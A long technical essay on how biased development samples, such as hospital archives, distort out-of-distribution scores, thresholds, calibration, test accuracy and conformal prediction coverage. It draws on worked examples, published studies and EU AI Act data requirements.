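Premise 1 is the perfect-sample assumption, which Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption". *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) divides it into three requirements: the inputs keep the same distribution, the relation between input and answer stays the same, and each example is independent of the others. Independence fails for a fund that trades on its own price forecasts, because the stock it forecasts next depends on how the last trade went. Independence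 is a more reasonable assumption for a fixed camera that identifies birds in a forest, since one bird's visit hardly affects which bird comes next.

Medical archives often don't meet these conditions. *Bayesian Sampling Bias Correction* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways this happens. A study may include no children or elderly people. Clinicians may leave out cases that seem trivial or ambiguous. A team may collect equal numbers of benign and malignant cases even though malignancy is rare in the population. In some datasets the patients come from clinics and the healthy people are volunteers, so the two groups differ in more than their health. Engineers can add more bias when they rebalance the data to improve their test results.

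### Five places where the sample matters

A biased sample first affects the features a network learns. Training reduces the average loss over the development data. If selection depends only on the input, this equals an average over production in which some inputs count more than others:

E_dev[loss] = E_prod[loss × P(S=1|x) / P(S=1)]

The hospital's archive holds 7,030 of the region's 100,000 people with a lesion, so P(S=1) is 0.0703. Dividing each lesion's selection probability by 0.0703 gives its weight in training, which is 0.014 for a plain mole (selection probability 0.001) and 1.42 for any other lesion (selection probability 0.1). Because a plain mole has a hundredth of the weight of any other lesion, the network gains little from features that describe plain moles well.

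The fitted score has the same problem. The mean naevus in a Mahalanobis score is mostly an average of naevi that looked odd enough to be referred, and a nearest-neighbour score stores thousands of odd lesions and only 30 plain ones.

The threshold is a quantile of development scores, so an engineer who sets it to flag 5% of inputs is flagging 5% of the development data. The share flagged in production may be quite different.

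Calibration, the step that turns a score into a probability, also depends on the mix of cases. Cho's example is a COVID-19 model trained in the winter of 2021, when the disease was widespread, and used in 2024. Suppose half of the people in the training data had the disease, and the model assigns a 90% probability of disease to people with a certain cough. By Bayes' rule, the cough multiplies the odds of disease by 9. If only 5% of the people tested in 2024 are infected, the same cough gives odds of 9 × 5/95 = 0.47, or a probability of 32%, but the model still returns 90%. Training on an archive with too many sick people causes the same error even if the disease has not become rarer.

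Finally, the held-out test set has the same bias as everything it is supposed to check. If the archive is split at random, 0.4% of the test set is plain moles, just like the training set. A model that was wrong about every plain mole would lose 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on the test set and 30 points in production.

With 1,000 test photographs and an accuracy of 95%, the usual confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side. This interval only describes how much accuracy would vary between random samples from the same archive, so it doesn't account for bias in the archive itself. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) warns that when test data under-represent a subgroup, both the measured accuracy and its confidence level may be unreliable for that subgroup.

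### Rare in production, or rarely collected

With p(x) for the frequency of input x in production, the selection identity from the first section is

p_dev(x) = p(x) P(S=1|x) / P(S=1)

p(x) × P(S=1|x) equals p_dev(x) × P(S=1) because both are the chance that a random member of the population has input x and enters the development data.

A density score is −log p_dev(x), and taking logarithms splits it into two parts:

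−log p_dev(x) = −log p(x) + log[P(S=1) / P(S=1|x)]

The first part measures how rare an input is in production. The second is positive for inputs that the hospital collects less often than average and negative for those it collects more often. The score is the sum of the two parts, and nobody can recover either one from it.

Suppose 300 people in the region have an unusual pale form of melanoma, and the archive includes one in ten of them. It then holds 30 photographs of pale melanomas and 30 of plain moles. A score based on how often each kind of lesion occurs in the archive gives both the same value, although 30,000 people have a plain mole, a hundred times as many. The hospital should want pale melanomas flagged, but flagging plain moles would send nearly a third of all patients to a dermatologist.

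Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction for a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe, but the car has to handle a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images, because that sign is within those conditions. Both signs may get a high out-of-distribution score, but the car needs more training data for the European one.

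A score fitted to a mildly biased sample can still rank inputs in roughly the right order. If one kind of lesion is ten times as common as another in production, it stays more common in the archive as long as its selection probability is more than a tenth of the other's. The share of inputs above a threshold is more sensitive to bias, because it depends on how common each kind is as well as on the order.

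### A threshold for two groups

Suppose 80% of production cases belong to group A and 20% to group B, but the development data are 99% A and 1% B. The groups might be patients with lighter and darker skin, or photographs from two makes of camera. Dividing each group's share of the development data by its share of production gives 1.24 for A and 0.05 for B, so a member of A is about 25 times as likely to enter the development data as a member of B.

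An engineer sets a threshold that flags about 5% of the development data. Since B is rare in that data, the threshold flags 97% of B and only 4% of A.

| | Share of development data | Flags, as % of development data | Share of production | Flags, as % of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99% | 3.96 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Group B | 1% | 0.97 | 20% | 19.4 |
| Total | 100% | 4.9 | 100% | 22.6 |

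The hospital planned for one flag in 20 cases but gets more than one in five. Group B makes up a fifth of the patients but 86% of the flags. The overall flag rate is close to the highest that these group proportions allow. If the threshold flagged every member of B and just enough of A to reach exactly 5% of the development data, it would flag 23.2% of production cases.

Whether the extra flags are useful depends on how often the model is wrong about B, and the development data contain little evidence on that. If the engineer keeps a fifth of 10,000 development cases for testing, the test set has about 20 members of B. Even if the model gets all 20 right, its true error rate on B could plausibly be as high as 14%, since a model with that error rate would still have a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

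If the model is right about 95% of B, among both flagged and unflagged cases, then in every 10,000 production cases the staff review 1,940 members of B to find 97 errors. Nearly everyone in B also waits for a dermatologist, while most of A gets an answer at once. If the model is right about only half of B, the same flags catch 970 errors and are well worth the work.

### Do scores measure rarity, and does rarity mean error?

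Some scores do rank inputs by rarity, at least approximately. Take the distance r to the k-th nearest of n training examples. In a space of d dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume c·r^d for some constant c, so it contains about n × p_dev(x) × c·r^d training examples. Setting this number equal to k gives

r ≈ [k / (n c p_dev(x))]^(1/d)

The distance grows as the density of the development data falls, so ranking inputs by distance is much like ranking them by rarity. The approximation is least accurate when k is 1, as in the dissimilarity index.

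This rarity depends on the space in which the engineer measures distance, as we saw with the network that mapped dogs onto cats. A softmax score has no comparable link to density.

We should expect a model to make more errors on rare inputs, since it has fewer examples of them to learn from, and Schumacher and colleagues found this pattern on their artificial map. But most errors can still occur on common inputs, because there are more of them. Suppose a model gets 40% of the rarest twentieth of inputs wrong, and 5% of the rest. In 100 cases, it would make an average of 2 errors on the rare inputs and 4.75 on the others. Flagging every rare input would catch only about 30% of the errors, even though the model is eight times as likely to be wrong on a rare input.

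Too few examples of one diagnosis can also cause errors on familiar-looking inputs. Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that undersampling part of the input space mostly makes a model less certain there, whereas undersampling a label puts the decision boundary in the wrong place. If an archive has too few melanomas relative to moles, the model will tend to classify ambiguous lesions as moles. The archive may contain hundreds of ambiguous lesions, so a score based on rarity would not flag these errors.

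A model is less accurate on cases that are rare in its training data. The hospital's model had 30 plain moles to learn from, however common they are in general practice. So if the hospital only wants the score to warn of errors, it doesn't need premise 3, that what is rare in the archive is rare in production. It does need the premise if it wants the score to reveal a broken camera or a new disease, or if it plans its staffing around the share of cases the score flagged in development.

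### A hidden factor that reverses the answer

In the two-group example, the bias causes so many flags that the clinics will almost certainly notice. A different bias can halve a model's accuracy without changing the number of flags.

Suppose a model uses age, weight and pulse to predict whether a sedative will calm a patient or agitate them. Half of all patients carry a gene variant that reverses the drug's effect. The variant is unrelated to age, weight and pulse, and nobody records it. The trial that supplied the development data excluded people who had reacted badly to a similar drug, which ruled out every carrier. The model predicts correctly for 95% of the people in the trial.

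Among carriers the right answer is reversed, so the model is right about only 5% of them. Its accuracy in production is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

which is no better than tossing a coin.

No score computed from the inputs can detect this. Let U be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. Selection depends on U alone, and half of the people with any given x are non-carriers, so

P(S=1|x) = P(S=1|U=0) × P(U=0|x) = P(S=1|U=0) × 0.5

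P(S=1 | x) is the same for every x, so it equals the average P(S=1), and the selection identity gives p_dev(x) = p(x). Once the model and the score are fixed, softmax confidence, ensemble spread and distance to the training data are all functions of x, so each has the same distribution in production as in fresh data from the trial. A threshold that flagged 5% of the trial still flags 5% in production, and a batch estimate based on confidence, as in the previous section, still comes out at about 95%.

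Cho's version of the argument is more extreme because he reverses the answer for everyone, so the better a model has learned the original relation, the worse it does. If a share h of patients in production have the hidden factor, the accuracy in this example is 0.95 − 0.9h, so a factor that affects one patient in ten lowers it from 95% to 86%.

The bias did harm by producing a false test result. A perfect sample would not have led to a better model, because half of the patients react one way and half the other, whatever their age, weight and pulse, so no model can exceed 50% accuracy with these features. But a test on a perfect sample would have revealed this, and the hospital would not have bought the model.

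Selection can also create a relation that doesn't exist in the population. Cho treats the data collection setting as dependent on both the input and the answer. Suppose 10% of 10,000 lesions are large and 1% are melanomas, with no link between size and disease. An archive keeps a photograph if the lesion is large or if a biopsy found melanoma. It holds 1,000 large lesions, of which 10 are melanomas, and 90 small lesions, all of them melanomas. A model trained on this archive would learn that small lesions are cancer, although 99% of small lesions in the population are harmless.

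### What unlabelled production inputs can reveal

Clinics take photographs long before anyone confirms the diagnoses, so an engineer can compare unlabelled production inputs with the archive early. According to the selection identity, p_dev(x)/p(x) equals P(S=1|x)/P(S=1), which is how much more or less likely than average an input was to enter the archive. She can use this ratio to detect any selection that changes the mix of inputs, provided she has enough data and compares the right property.

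In the two-group example, 100 production cases would be enough if the records show who belongs to B. If B's true share were 1%, the chance of finding five or more members of B among 100 cases would be about 0.3%, whereas the clinics would typically find about 20. A comparison based on the network's features might need many more cases, because a network trained almost entirely on A may not have learned to distinguish the groups.

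The hospital can learn more by comparing the inputs than from the flag rate alone. The 22.6% flag rate could arise because group B is common in production, or because the development data were a perfect sample of ordinary cases and 18.6% of production now consists of outliers, all of them flagged. In the first case the hospital should collect more examples of B, and in the second it should find out what has changed in the clinics.

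Even by comparing inputs precisely, the engineer can't tell whether selection depended on the input or on the answer. Suppose an archive contains equal numbers of melanomas and moles, and 80% of the melanomas but only 20% of the moles have an irregular edge. Half of the archive's lesions are then irregular. In production, she finds that only 26% are, which she can explain in at least two ways.

| | If selection depended on appearance | If selection depended on diagnosis |
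|---|---|---|
| Melanomas among production lesions | 36% | 10% |
| Chance that an irregular lesion is a melanoma | 80% | 31% |
| Chance that a regular lesion is a melanoma | 20% | 3% |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled photographs exactly, but they lead to different advice for a patient with an irregular lesion. To choose between them, the engineer has to know how the archive was compiled or obtain some diagnoses.

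In the sedative example, the hospital could not find the problem by collecting more inputs, but the true answers for a few patients would expose it. If a model is right 95% of the time, the chance of six or more errors among 20 randomly chosen patients is about 3 in 10,000. If it is right 50% of the time, the chance is 98%. The 20 patients have to come from production, because another 20 from the trial would only confirm the 95%.

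### Why engineers keep the assumption

The best defence of the assumption is that it makes error bounds possible. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by researchers and engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, point out that measured error is a good approximation of true error if the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning theory can then give a limit on the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

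true error ≤ measured error + ε

For a finished model and a separate test set of n cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039, so for a model with a measured error of 5%, the upper bound on the true error is 8.9%. A bound calculated this way holds for at least 95% of random test sets, regardless of how the model works or what the distribution looks like. Bounds that rely on the training data are much weaker for deep networks, as Delseny and colleagues note, because ε is large at practical sample sizes.

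The bound requires the test cases to be independent as well as drawn from the right distribution. If the 1,000 photographs show only 100 patients, with ten nearly identical pictures of each, the test set contains about as much information as 100 cases, and ε rises to 0.12.

Cho's reversal shows that no model can do well on every possible production distribution, so an engineer who gives up the perfect-sample assumption must restrict the possible distributions in some other way. She could train the model for the worst distribution within some distance of the development data. Cho objects that this is hard to optimise, and that it is often unclear how to measure the distance or how large to make it. People do at least know how to carry out random sampling.

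Delseny and colleagues describe several sampling methods. In simple random sampling, every case has the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and samples each separately, so a sample of 1,000 from the two-group population would contain exactly 800 members of A and 200 of B. Cluster sampling picks whole units, such as clinics, and takes every case from them. Systematic sampling takes every k-th case. The hospital could ask randomly chosen clinics to photograph every fiftieth lesion, including those the doctor would dismiss at a glance, and follow up the diagnoses.

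A representative sample is easier to collect in some fields than in others. Delseny and colleagues, citing a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, consider mammography a favourable case because the images all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions. The images vary mostly with age, genetics and other traits that a sampling plan can take into account. For video in open settings, they call a similar approach futile unless the designers severely restrict where the system may operate.

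They also say that nobody can show that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution, although inputs that deviate from the sample may show that it isn't. The main evidence that a sample is random is therefore a record of how people drew it. Such a record would have shown that the sedative trial's sample wasn't random, because the exclusion rule was written down even though the gene was not.

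### What assurance guidance and the law require

"Representative" has several meanings. For Delseny and colleagues, a representative sample has key characteristics in similar proportions to the population. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes a looser common usage, in which a dataset is representative if it supports the development of an accurate model for the target population. A dataset with equal numbers from groups A and B might meet the looser definition, because the model would have plenty of examples of each, but it would fail the stricter one. An engineer who used it to set a threshold or estimate overall accuracy would still have to allow for the true proportions.

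Hodge and colleagues ask for development data that are complete, relevant, accurate and balanced. "Balanced" means that the distribution within and between classes suits the purpose of training, testing or verification, so it also permits a deliberate departure from the production mix. Developers who depart from that mix on purpose know by how much, but those who use a hospital archive rarely know how far its mix differs from production.

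A discussion paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepared for a 2026 meeting lists controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness as part of AI assurance. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that, under EASA's planned test for representativeness, data should follow the distribution prescribed for the input space, and developers should check this with goodness-of-fit tests on operating parameters. For example, a team might specify how often each altitude and closing speed should occur, then test whether its data match.

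Other people can inspect and criticise a written target. But the test compares the data with a specification that may be wrong about production. If a team had prescribed 99% of A and 1% of B, the biased dataset would pass. The test would also miss any factor that nobody lists as an operating parameter, like the gene variant. EASA's requirements were still proposals when it published a draft on AI trustworthiness for comment on 10 November 2025, a date given in the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

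Delseny and colleagues could not agree on which datasets have to be representative. One proposal, which they call very controversial within their group, would require only the test set to be representative. The objections are that developers would discover weak training data late and would lose one level of verification. The proposal has some merit, because a training set may reasonably contain extra examples of rare cases. But the data used for thresholds and calibration need to match the production mix as much as the test set does.

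The EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. A developer may meet the standard with a combination of datasets.

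The Article does not require random sampling, and it sets no numerical limit on how far the data may differ from production data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), discussing a draft with the same wording, notes that "sufficiently" has no legal definition, so developers have to decide what it means until standards or guidelines define it. A dataset would be hard to defend under any reasonable reading if a group made up 1% of it but 20% of the intended patients.

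For hidden factors, the documentation duties matter more. Developers must have practices that cover how they collected the data, what they assume the data measure and represent, which biases are likely, and which gaps need attention. A developer who followed these rules in the sedative trial would have to record that the trial excluded people with earlier bad reactions, and consider whether this mattered. That might lead someone to test the model on such people, whereas no statistical check of the recorded inputs would.

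None of these duties applies yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The hospital's lesion model would probably fall under Annex I, which covers medical devices. For aircraft, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

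## What biased development data do to the scores

To measure how sampling bias affects a score, a researcher can take data that represent a whole population, exclude some by a known rule, and fit the model and the score to the rest. If the score then fails on the full data but works when fitted without the exclusion, the exclusion caused the failure. Many studies instead train a model on data from one place and test it on data from another. The two places may differ in their cameras and patients as well as in how people chose the cases, so the results don't show how much of a failure came from sampling.

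A biased development sample can make a score flag inputs that the model handles well or pass inputs that the model gets wrong. Some biased samples cause both errors.

### Ten samples around each place

The 972 simulated surveys of Europe all used samples drawn at random from the whole map. In a further example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 samples in clusters, ten around each of 50 places. They cross-validated a random forest on these samples both with ten random folds and by leaving out one whole cluster at a time. The two methods give different areas of applicability.

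| Cross-validation | Estimated error | True error inside the matching area |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters left out | 0.039 | 0.043 |

As in the soil survey of 50 fields, random folds give a small error and a small area, which here covers little more than the surroundings of the clusters. The other method gives a considerably larger area, with an average error of still only 0.043 for a response that runs from 0 to 1. A mapmaker who can accept that error would reject many usable predictions by choosing random folds.

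She makes the opposite mistake if she quotes the random-fold error for the larger area, where the true error is twice the 0.021 she reports. She might easily believe the figure, because the same map had a cross-validation error of 0.08 with 50 unclustered samples, and ten times as much data should reduce it.

Both estimates in the table are slightly too low, but each is close to the true error in its own area, so the method worked despite this bias once the folds matched the clusters. However, this was an easy test, because the 50 places were chosen at random and the clusters therefore covered Europe about as well as the original samples did. A survey confined to lowlands would be a harder test. Meyer and Pebesma call for more systematic studies of different sampling designs.

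### Cell counts between 50 and 150

A 90% prediction interval should contain the true answer in 90% of cases. The share of answers that it does contain is its coverage. Conformal prediction is a simple way to build such intervals for any regressor. The engineer records the absolute errors on a validation set, finds the value Q that 90% of them don't exceed, and returns the interval

[f(x) − Q, f(x) + Q]

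for every new input. The interval contains the answer with a probability of at least 90% if the validation cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The guarantee requires nothing of the network itself.

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests this method and nine others on predicting the number of cells in artificial microscope images, which contain between 1 and 200 cells. In the unbiased version, the training, validation and test images are all drawn at random. In a second version, the training and validation images contain only 50 to 150 cells, while the test images still cover the full range. In a third, no training or validation images come from the middle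 of the range. Selecting images by their true cell count also changes the mix of inputs, because the cells are visible in the image.

Five of the methods give an interval for every image:

- conformal prediction
- an ensemble of five networks, whose spread sets the width
- a "Gaussian" network, which outputs a mean and a variance
- an ensemble of five Gaussian networks
- quantile regression, in which a network outputs the two ends of the interval

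The other five methods add a filter that withholds the prediction when an image's OOD score is too high. The density filter fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the training features, and the neighbour filter uses the average distance to the ten nearest training images. The variance filters use the Gaussian network's predicted variance or the spread of the ensemble's means. Each filter's threshold accepts 95% of validation images. Gustafsson and colleagues also adjusted every method's intervals so that coverage on the validation images was exactly 90%.

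The table gives coverage on the test images in per cent, with the share of images the filter accepted in brackets. The last two columns are for two real datasets described below.

| Method | Unbiased | Only 50–150 cells | No middle counts | Other countries | Filled hearts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 91 | 55 | 64 | 87 | 60 |
| Ensemble | 90 | 50 | 68 | 87 | 71 |
| Gaussian | 90 | 54 | 66 | 84 | 73 |
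| Gaussian ensemble | 90 | 59 | 71 | 87 | 80 |
| Quantile regression | 90 | 52 | 64 | 82 | 71 |
| Gaussian + density filter | 91 (95) | 89 (54) | 89 (49) | 85 (94) | 75 (71) |
| Gaussian + neighbour filter | 90 (95) | 86 (57) | 87 (54) | 85 (93) | 74 (91) |
| Gaussian + variance filter | 90 (96) | 69 (69) | 65 (97) | 85 (93) | 75 (69) |
| Gaussian ensemble + density filter | 90 (95) | 88 (54) | 90 (49) | 87 (94) | 80 (65) |
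| Gaussian ensemble + variance filter | 90 (95) | 66 (75) | 68 (91) | 85 (87) | 76 (69) |

All ten methods work well on the unbiased data. When the networks are trained on images with 50 to 150 cells, the five methods without a filter cover only 50% to 59% of the true counts. If each count is equally common in the test, about half of the test images lie outside the training range. If conformal prediction, which covers 55% overall, still covers 90% of the images inside that range, it covers only about 21% of those outside. Its intervals extend about 7 cells either side of the prediction. If a network answered 150, the top of its training range, for an image with 198 cells, it would be wrong by 48 and the interval would miss the true count.

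The guarantee remains true, because it applies only under a condition that the biased selection broke. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can give a false sense of security to users who don't examine this condition. Coverage fell each time the researchers widened the range of the test images. Intervals meant to hold 80% of the answers failed in a similar way.

The density filter did much better. It accepted 54% of the test images, and coverage on those was 89%. Its figures imply a coverage of about 14% on the images it rejected, so it removed mostly images whose intervals would have been wrong. This is close to the best possible result for a filter, but it would send 46% of images to a person, which is far more than the 5% a user might have planned for.

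The variance filters passed many of the failures. With no middle counts in the training data, the Gaussian network's variance hardly rose in that gap, so its filter accepted 97% of the images. The ensemble's variance filter lowered coverage slightly, from 71% to 68%, so coverage among the images it rejected must have been about 96%. When the networks disagree, they produce a wide interval, which is more likely to contain the answer. In this test, the filter therefore removed cases where the wide interval already showed the uncertainty, and kept many where the networks made similar errors.

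Gustafsson and colleagues repeated the experiment with computer-drawn chairs, where the task is to predict the angle at which a chair is turned. When the development data lacked either the extreme angles or the middle angles, coverage without a filter was 61% to 75%. The density filter restored it to 90% to 91%.

### Hearts, countries and hospitals

The density filter's success did not carry over to real images. In the heart data, the task is to predict the volume of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, from one frame of an ultrasound video. The training and validation frames show the ventricle at the end of a contraction, when its volume is small, and the test frames show it just before a contraction, when it is full. Gustafsson and colleagues chose the frames to create this difference. But because the development data contain no full ventricles, they represent a different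 population from the test data, rather than a biased sample of the same population.

With the Gaussian network, the density filter rejected 29% of the filled hearts but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Coverage on the rejected images must have been about 68%, only slightly lower than on the accepted ones. The filter therefore discarded many good intervals and passed many bad ones. The neighbour filter accepted 91% of the images and left coverage almost unchanged.

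In four of the other five real datasets, the comparison is between data from different sources, so the shift is only observed. The fifth is a set of brain scans divided at random, for which coverage without a filter was between 87% and 89%. The satellite images in the table are used to predict an index of household wealth in Africa, and the training and test images come from different countries. Coverage was between 82% and 87%, which is too low but far better than in the biased cell data. Leaving a country out of the sample does little harm if its landscape and wealth are related in the same way as elsewhere.

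The shift did more damage with aerial photographs of buildings, where the training images came from two American cities and the test images from a rural part of Austria. The neighbour filter rejected 16% of the Austrian images, and coverage fell from 70% to 65% among those it kept, because coverage was about 95% among those it rejected. The density filter rejected 35% and raised coverage to 77%.

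One dataset close to the hospital's problem involves predicting the area of a skin lesion in pixels, with training photographs from Austria and test photographs from Australia. The five methods without a filter had coverage between 71% and 82%. Adding the density filter to the Gaussian network raised its coverage from 80% to 82% and rejected 15% of the photographs. If a hospital sent those 15% to a doctor, the intervals for the rest would still miss the true area nearly twice as often as intended.

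No method was consistently the safest choice, either. Of the five unfiltered methods, the Gaussian ensemble had the best coverage on hearts and conformal prediction had the worst. On microscope images of tissue from another hospital, conformal prediction had the best coverage, at 84%, and the Gaussian ensemble had the worst, at only 55%.

Gustafsson and colleagues can't explain why the density filter works on artificial images and fails on real ones, though they suggest that real images may need a better density model. Cell count is probably one of the main differences between the artificial images, so an unfamiliar count produces unfamiliar features. Hearts differ in many ways besides volume, and those differences can hide a change in volume. The networks were small ResNet-34 models from 2023, working on 64 by 64 pixel images, and current networks might give different figures. A better network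 would not restore the conformal guarantee, though, because restricting the sample by the true answer would still break exchangeability.

### Classes with few examples

A distance score can treat a rare class unfairly even if its few examples are a random selection from that class. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to a class mean, and the engineer has to estimate this mean from the examples she has. Suppose the features of each class follow a normal distribution and she knows their covariance exactly. If a class has n_c examples and the network has D features, the average score of a new member, measured from the estimated mean of its own class, is

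D × (1 + 1/n_c)

The 1/n_c term comes from error in the estimated class mean. With 512 features, the average score is 512.2 for a class with 3,000 examples and 529 for a class with 30. Scores within a class have a standard deviation of about 32, so the two averages differ by roughly half a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of the common class would flag about 13% of the rare one, if no other class mean is closer.

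The nearest-neighbour score has a similar problem if k is too large. The hospital's archive contains 30 plain moles, so with k = 10 the score of a new plain mole can depend only on other plain moles. With k = 50, at least 20 of the 50 nearest photographs must show something else. The score then measures the distance from plain moles to other lesions, so every plain mole may look unusual.

In these two calculations, the score flags ordinary inputs. When a class has too few examples, the network can also map its members to the same region as a common class, as happened with the dogs and cats. Those members then get wrong labels but low distance scores, so the score doesn't flag them.

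### Groups and confident errors

Under-represented groups can differ from the rest of the data in something other than class. For example, the two groups in the previous section could be patients with the same diagnoses but different skin tones. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) examines the sources of bias in outlier detectors through "data-centric factors", and a group's share of the data is an obvious candidate for such a factor.

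In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can widen the accuracy gap between groups, even while average accuracy improves.

The paper explains the effect through the distribution of margins in each group. One way to define a margin m is as the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, accuracy on the answered cases is

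P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

Raising the threshold improves this figure only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the following invented example, that happens in group A but not in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Right without a filter | 8,100 (90%) | 600 (60%) | 8,700 (87%) |
| Answered with confidence | 6,480 | 300 | 6,780 |
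| Right among those answered | 6,300 (97%) | 150 (50%) | 6,450 (95%) |

The filter raises average accuracy from 87% to 95%, so a hospital that looks only at the average would think it works well. In group B, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and 70% of patients get no answer from the model, compared with 28% in group A. The filter flags many patients in group B whom the model would have diagnosed correctly, and lets through 150 wrong diagnoses in that group.

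*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* also found that filters can work well if the model is equally accurate in all groups before filtering. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that summarises the study, describes accuracy without a filter as a strong indicator of how large the disparity will become. An engineer with enough labelled cases from each group can therefore check for this danger before choosing a threshold.

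The study is good evidence that filters can harm a group with low accuracy. But it leaves open how the training data produce different margin distributions, so it doesn't show that under-sampling the group makes the model's errors confident. The survey links the effect to spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies an answer in the training data without reliably indicating it.

### A correlation made by selection

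A biased sample can create a correlation of this kind. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) did this deliberately in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*. They used Mechanical MNIST, a dataset that turns each handwritten digit into a block of material, with a stiff digit and a soft background. The task is to predict how much energy the block stores when it is stretched in two directions in a simulation.

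Yuan and colleagues added up the stiffness of all 784 squares in each block to get a total, V. They standardised V and the energy y by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then gave block i a selection weight of

|r|^(−5 |y_i − sign(r) V_i|)

With r = 15, a block whose standardised energy equals its standardised stiffness has a weight of 1. If the two differ by half a standard deviation, the weight is 15^(−2.5), or about 1/870. The selected blocks therefore lie close to the line y = V, so total stiffness appears to predict energy very well. A negative r makes blocks near y = −V more likely to be selected, and r = 1 gives every block the same chance of selection.

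The development data consisted of 9,800 blocks selected with r = 15 and 200 selected with r = −2. A fifth of the 10,000 blocks served as validation data. Yuan and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, 15 times from different starting points and averaged the predictions. With ordinary training, the typical error was 5.4 on the validation blocks but 13.2 on a representative sample selected with r = 1. Validation on the biased sample therefore understated the error in the whole population by more than half.

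Selection here depends on both the input and the answer, which is normally the most difficult case. But the simulation computes the energy from the stiffness map, so the same map always has the same energy. Selection therefore doesn't change the relation between input and answer, and it wouldn't affect a perfect model. The bias did harm by changing which blocks the network learned from.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the extra error to the spurious correlation, but their figures support this only in part. If the network had relied mainly on V, it should have done worst on test blocks selected for the opposite correlation, but its error on those was about 11, lower than on the representative sample. The representative sample includes blocks far from both lines, which are rare in the development data, so gaps in coverage may explain part of the error.

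The study didn't test an OOD score, but its description of the inputs suggests that the bias would be hard to detect. Along the first principal component, the direction in which the training inputs vary most, the main training sample had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 217, while the representative sample had a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 211. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a rule that flags the most extreme 5% of the training sample in this direction would flag about 5.5% of the population. The flag rate would hardly change, even though the error more than doubled. A score that used other directions might do better.

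The bias can also mislead an engineer who compares models. Yuan and colleagues tried three training methods intended to cope with unfamiliar data. The best, inter-gradient alignment, penalises a network when its two training samples would pull its parameters in different directions. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced LeNet's error on the representative sample from 13.2 to 11.7 but raised its validation error from 5.4 to 6.2, so an engineer who chose by validation error would have picked the worse model. When the experiment used letters instead of digits, none of the three methods improved LeNet.

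For classifiers, Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which most of the training pictures of cats and dogs were bluish and a minority were greenish. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on a test set of greenish pictures.

Such features can also affect OOD scores directly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that compared images with and without an artefact, such as a foreign object in a medical image. Some artefacts produced logits as large as those of ordinary images. If an artefact resembles the signs of one class, the network becomes confident, and a confidence-based score treats the image as in-distribution. If rulers accompany melanomas in the archive, a ruler in a photograph of a harmless mole could have this effect.

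### Red ink and black ink

Anthony and colleagues' own study concerns a bias that is easy to mistake for sampling bias. Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a lesion with ink, which then appears in the photograph. Anthony and colleagues removed every image with ink, a ruler or a colour chart from a public collection of skin images before training networks to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They then tested whether OOD scores could detect the images with ink or colour charts.

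The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Lesions in the collection are reddish brown on average, so the score was better at detecting ink closer in colour to the lesions. This is surprising because people usually expect outliers that look less like the training data to be easier to detect. The name of the effect comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

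The study removed all the marked images from the training sample, so both colours of ink had a selection probability of zero. The difference between red and black ink therefore reflects a bias of the detector.

Photographs with red marks might differ from those with black marks in other ways, for example if different clinics use different pens. To check for this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the photographs, turning red, orange and yellow charts black and giving charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. Most scores still detected the lesion-coloured charts better.

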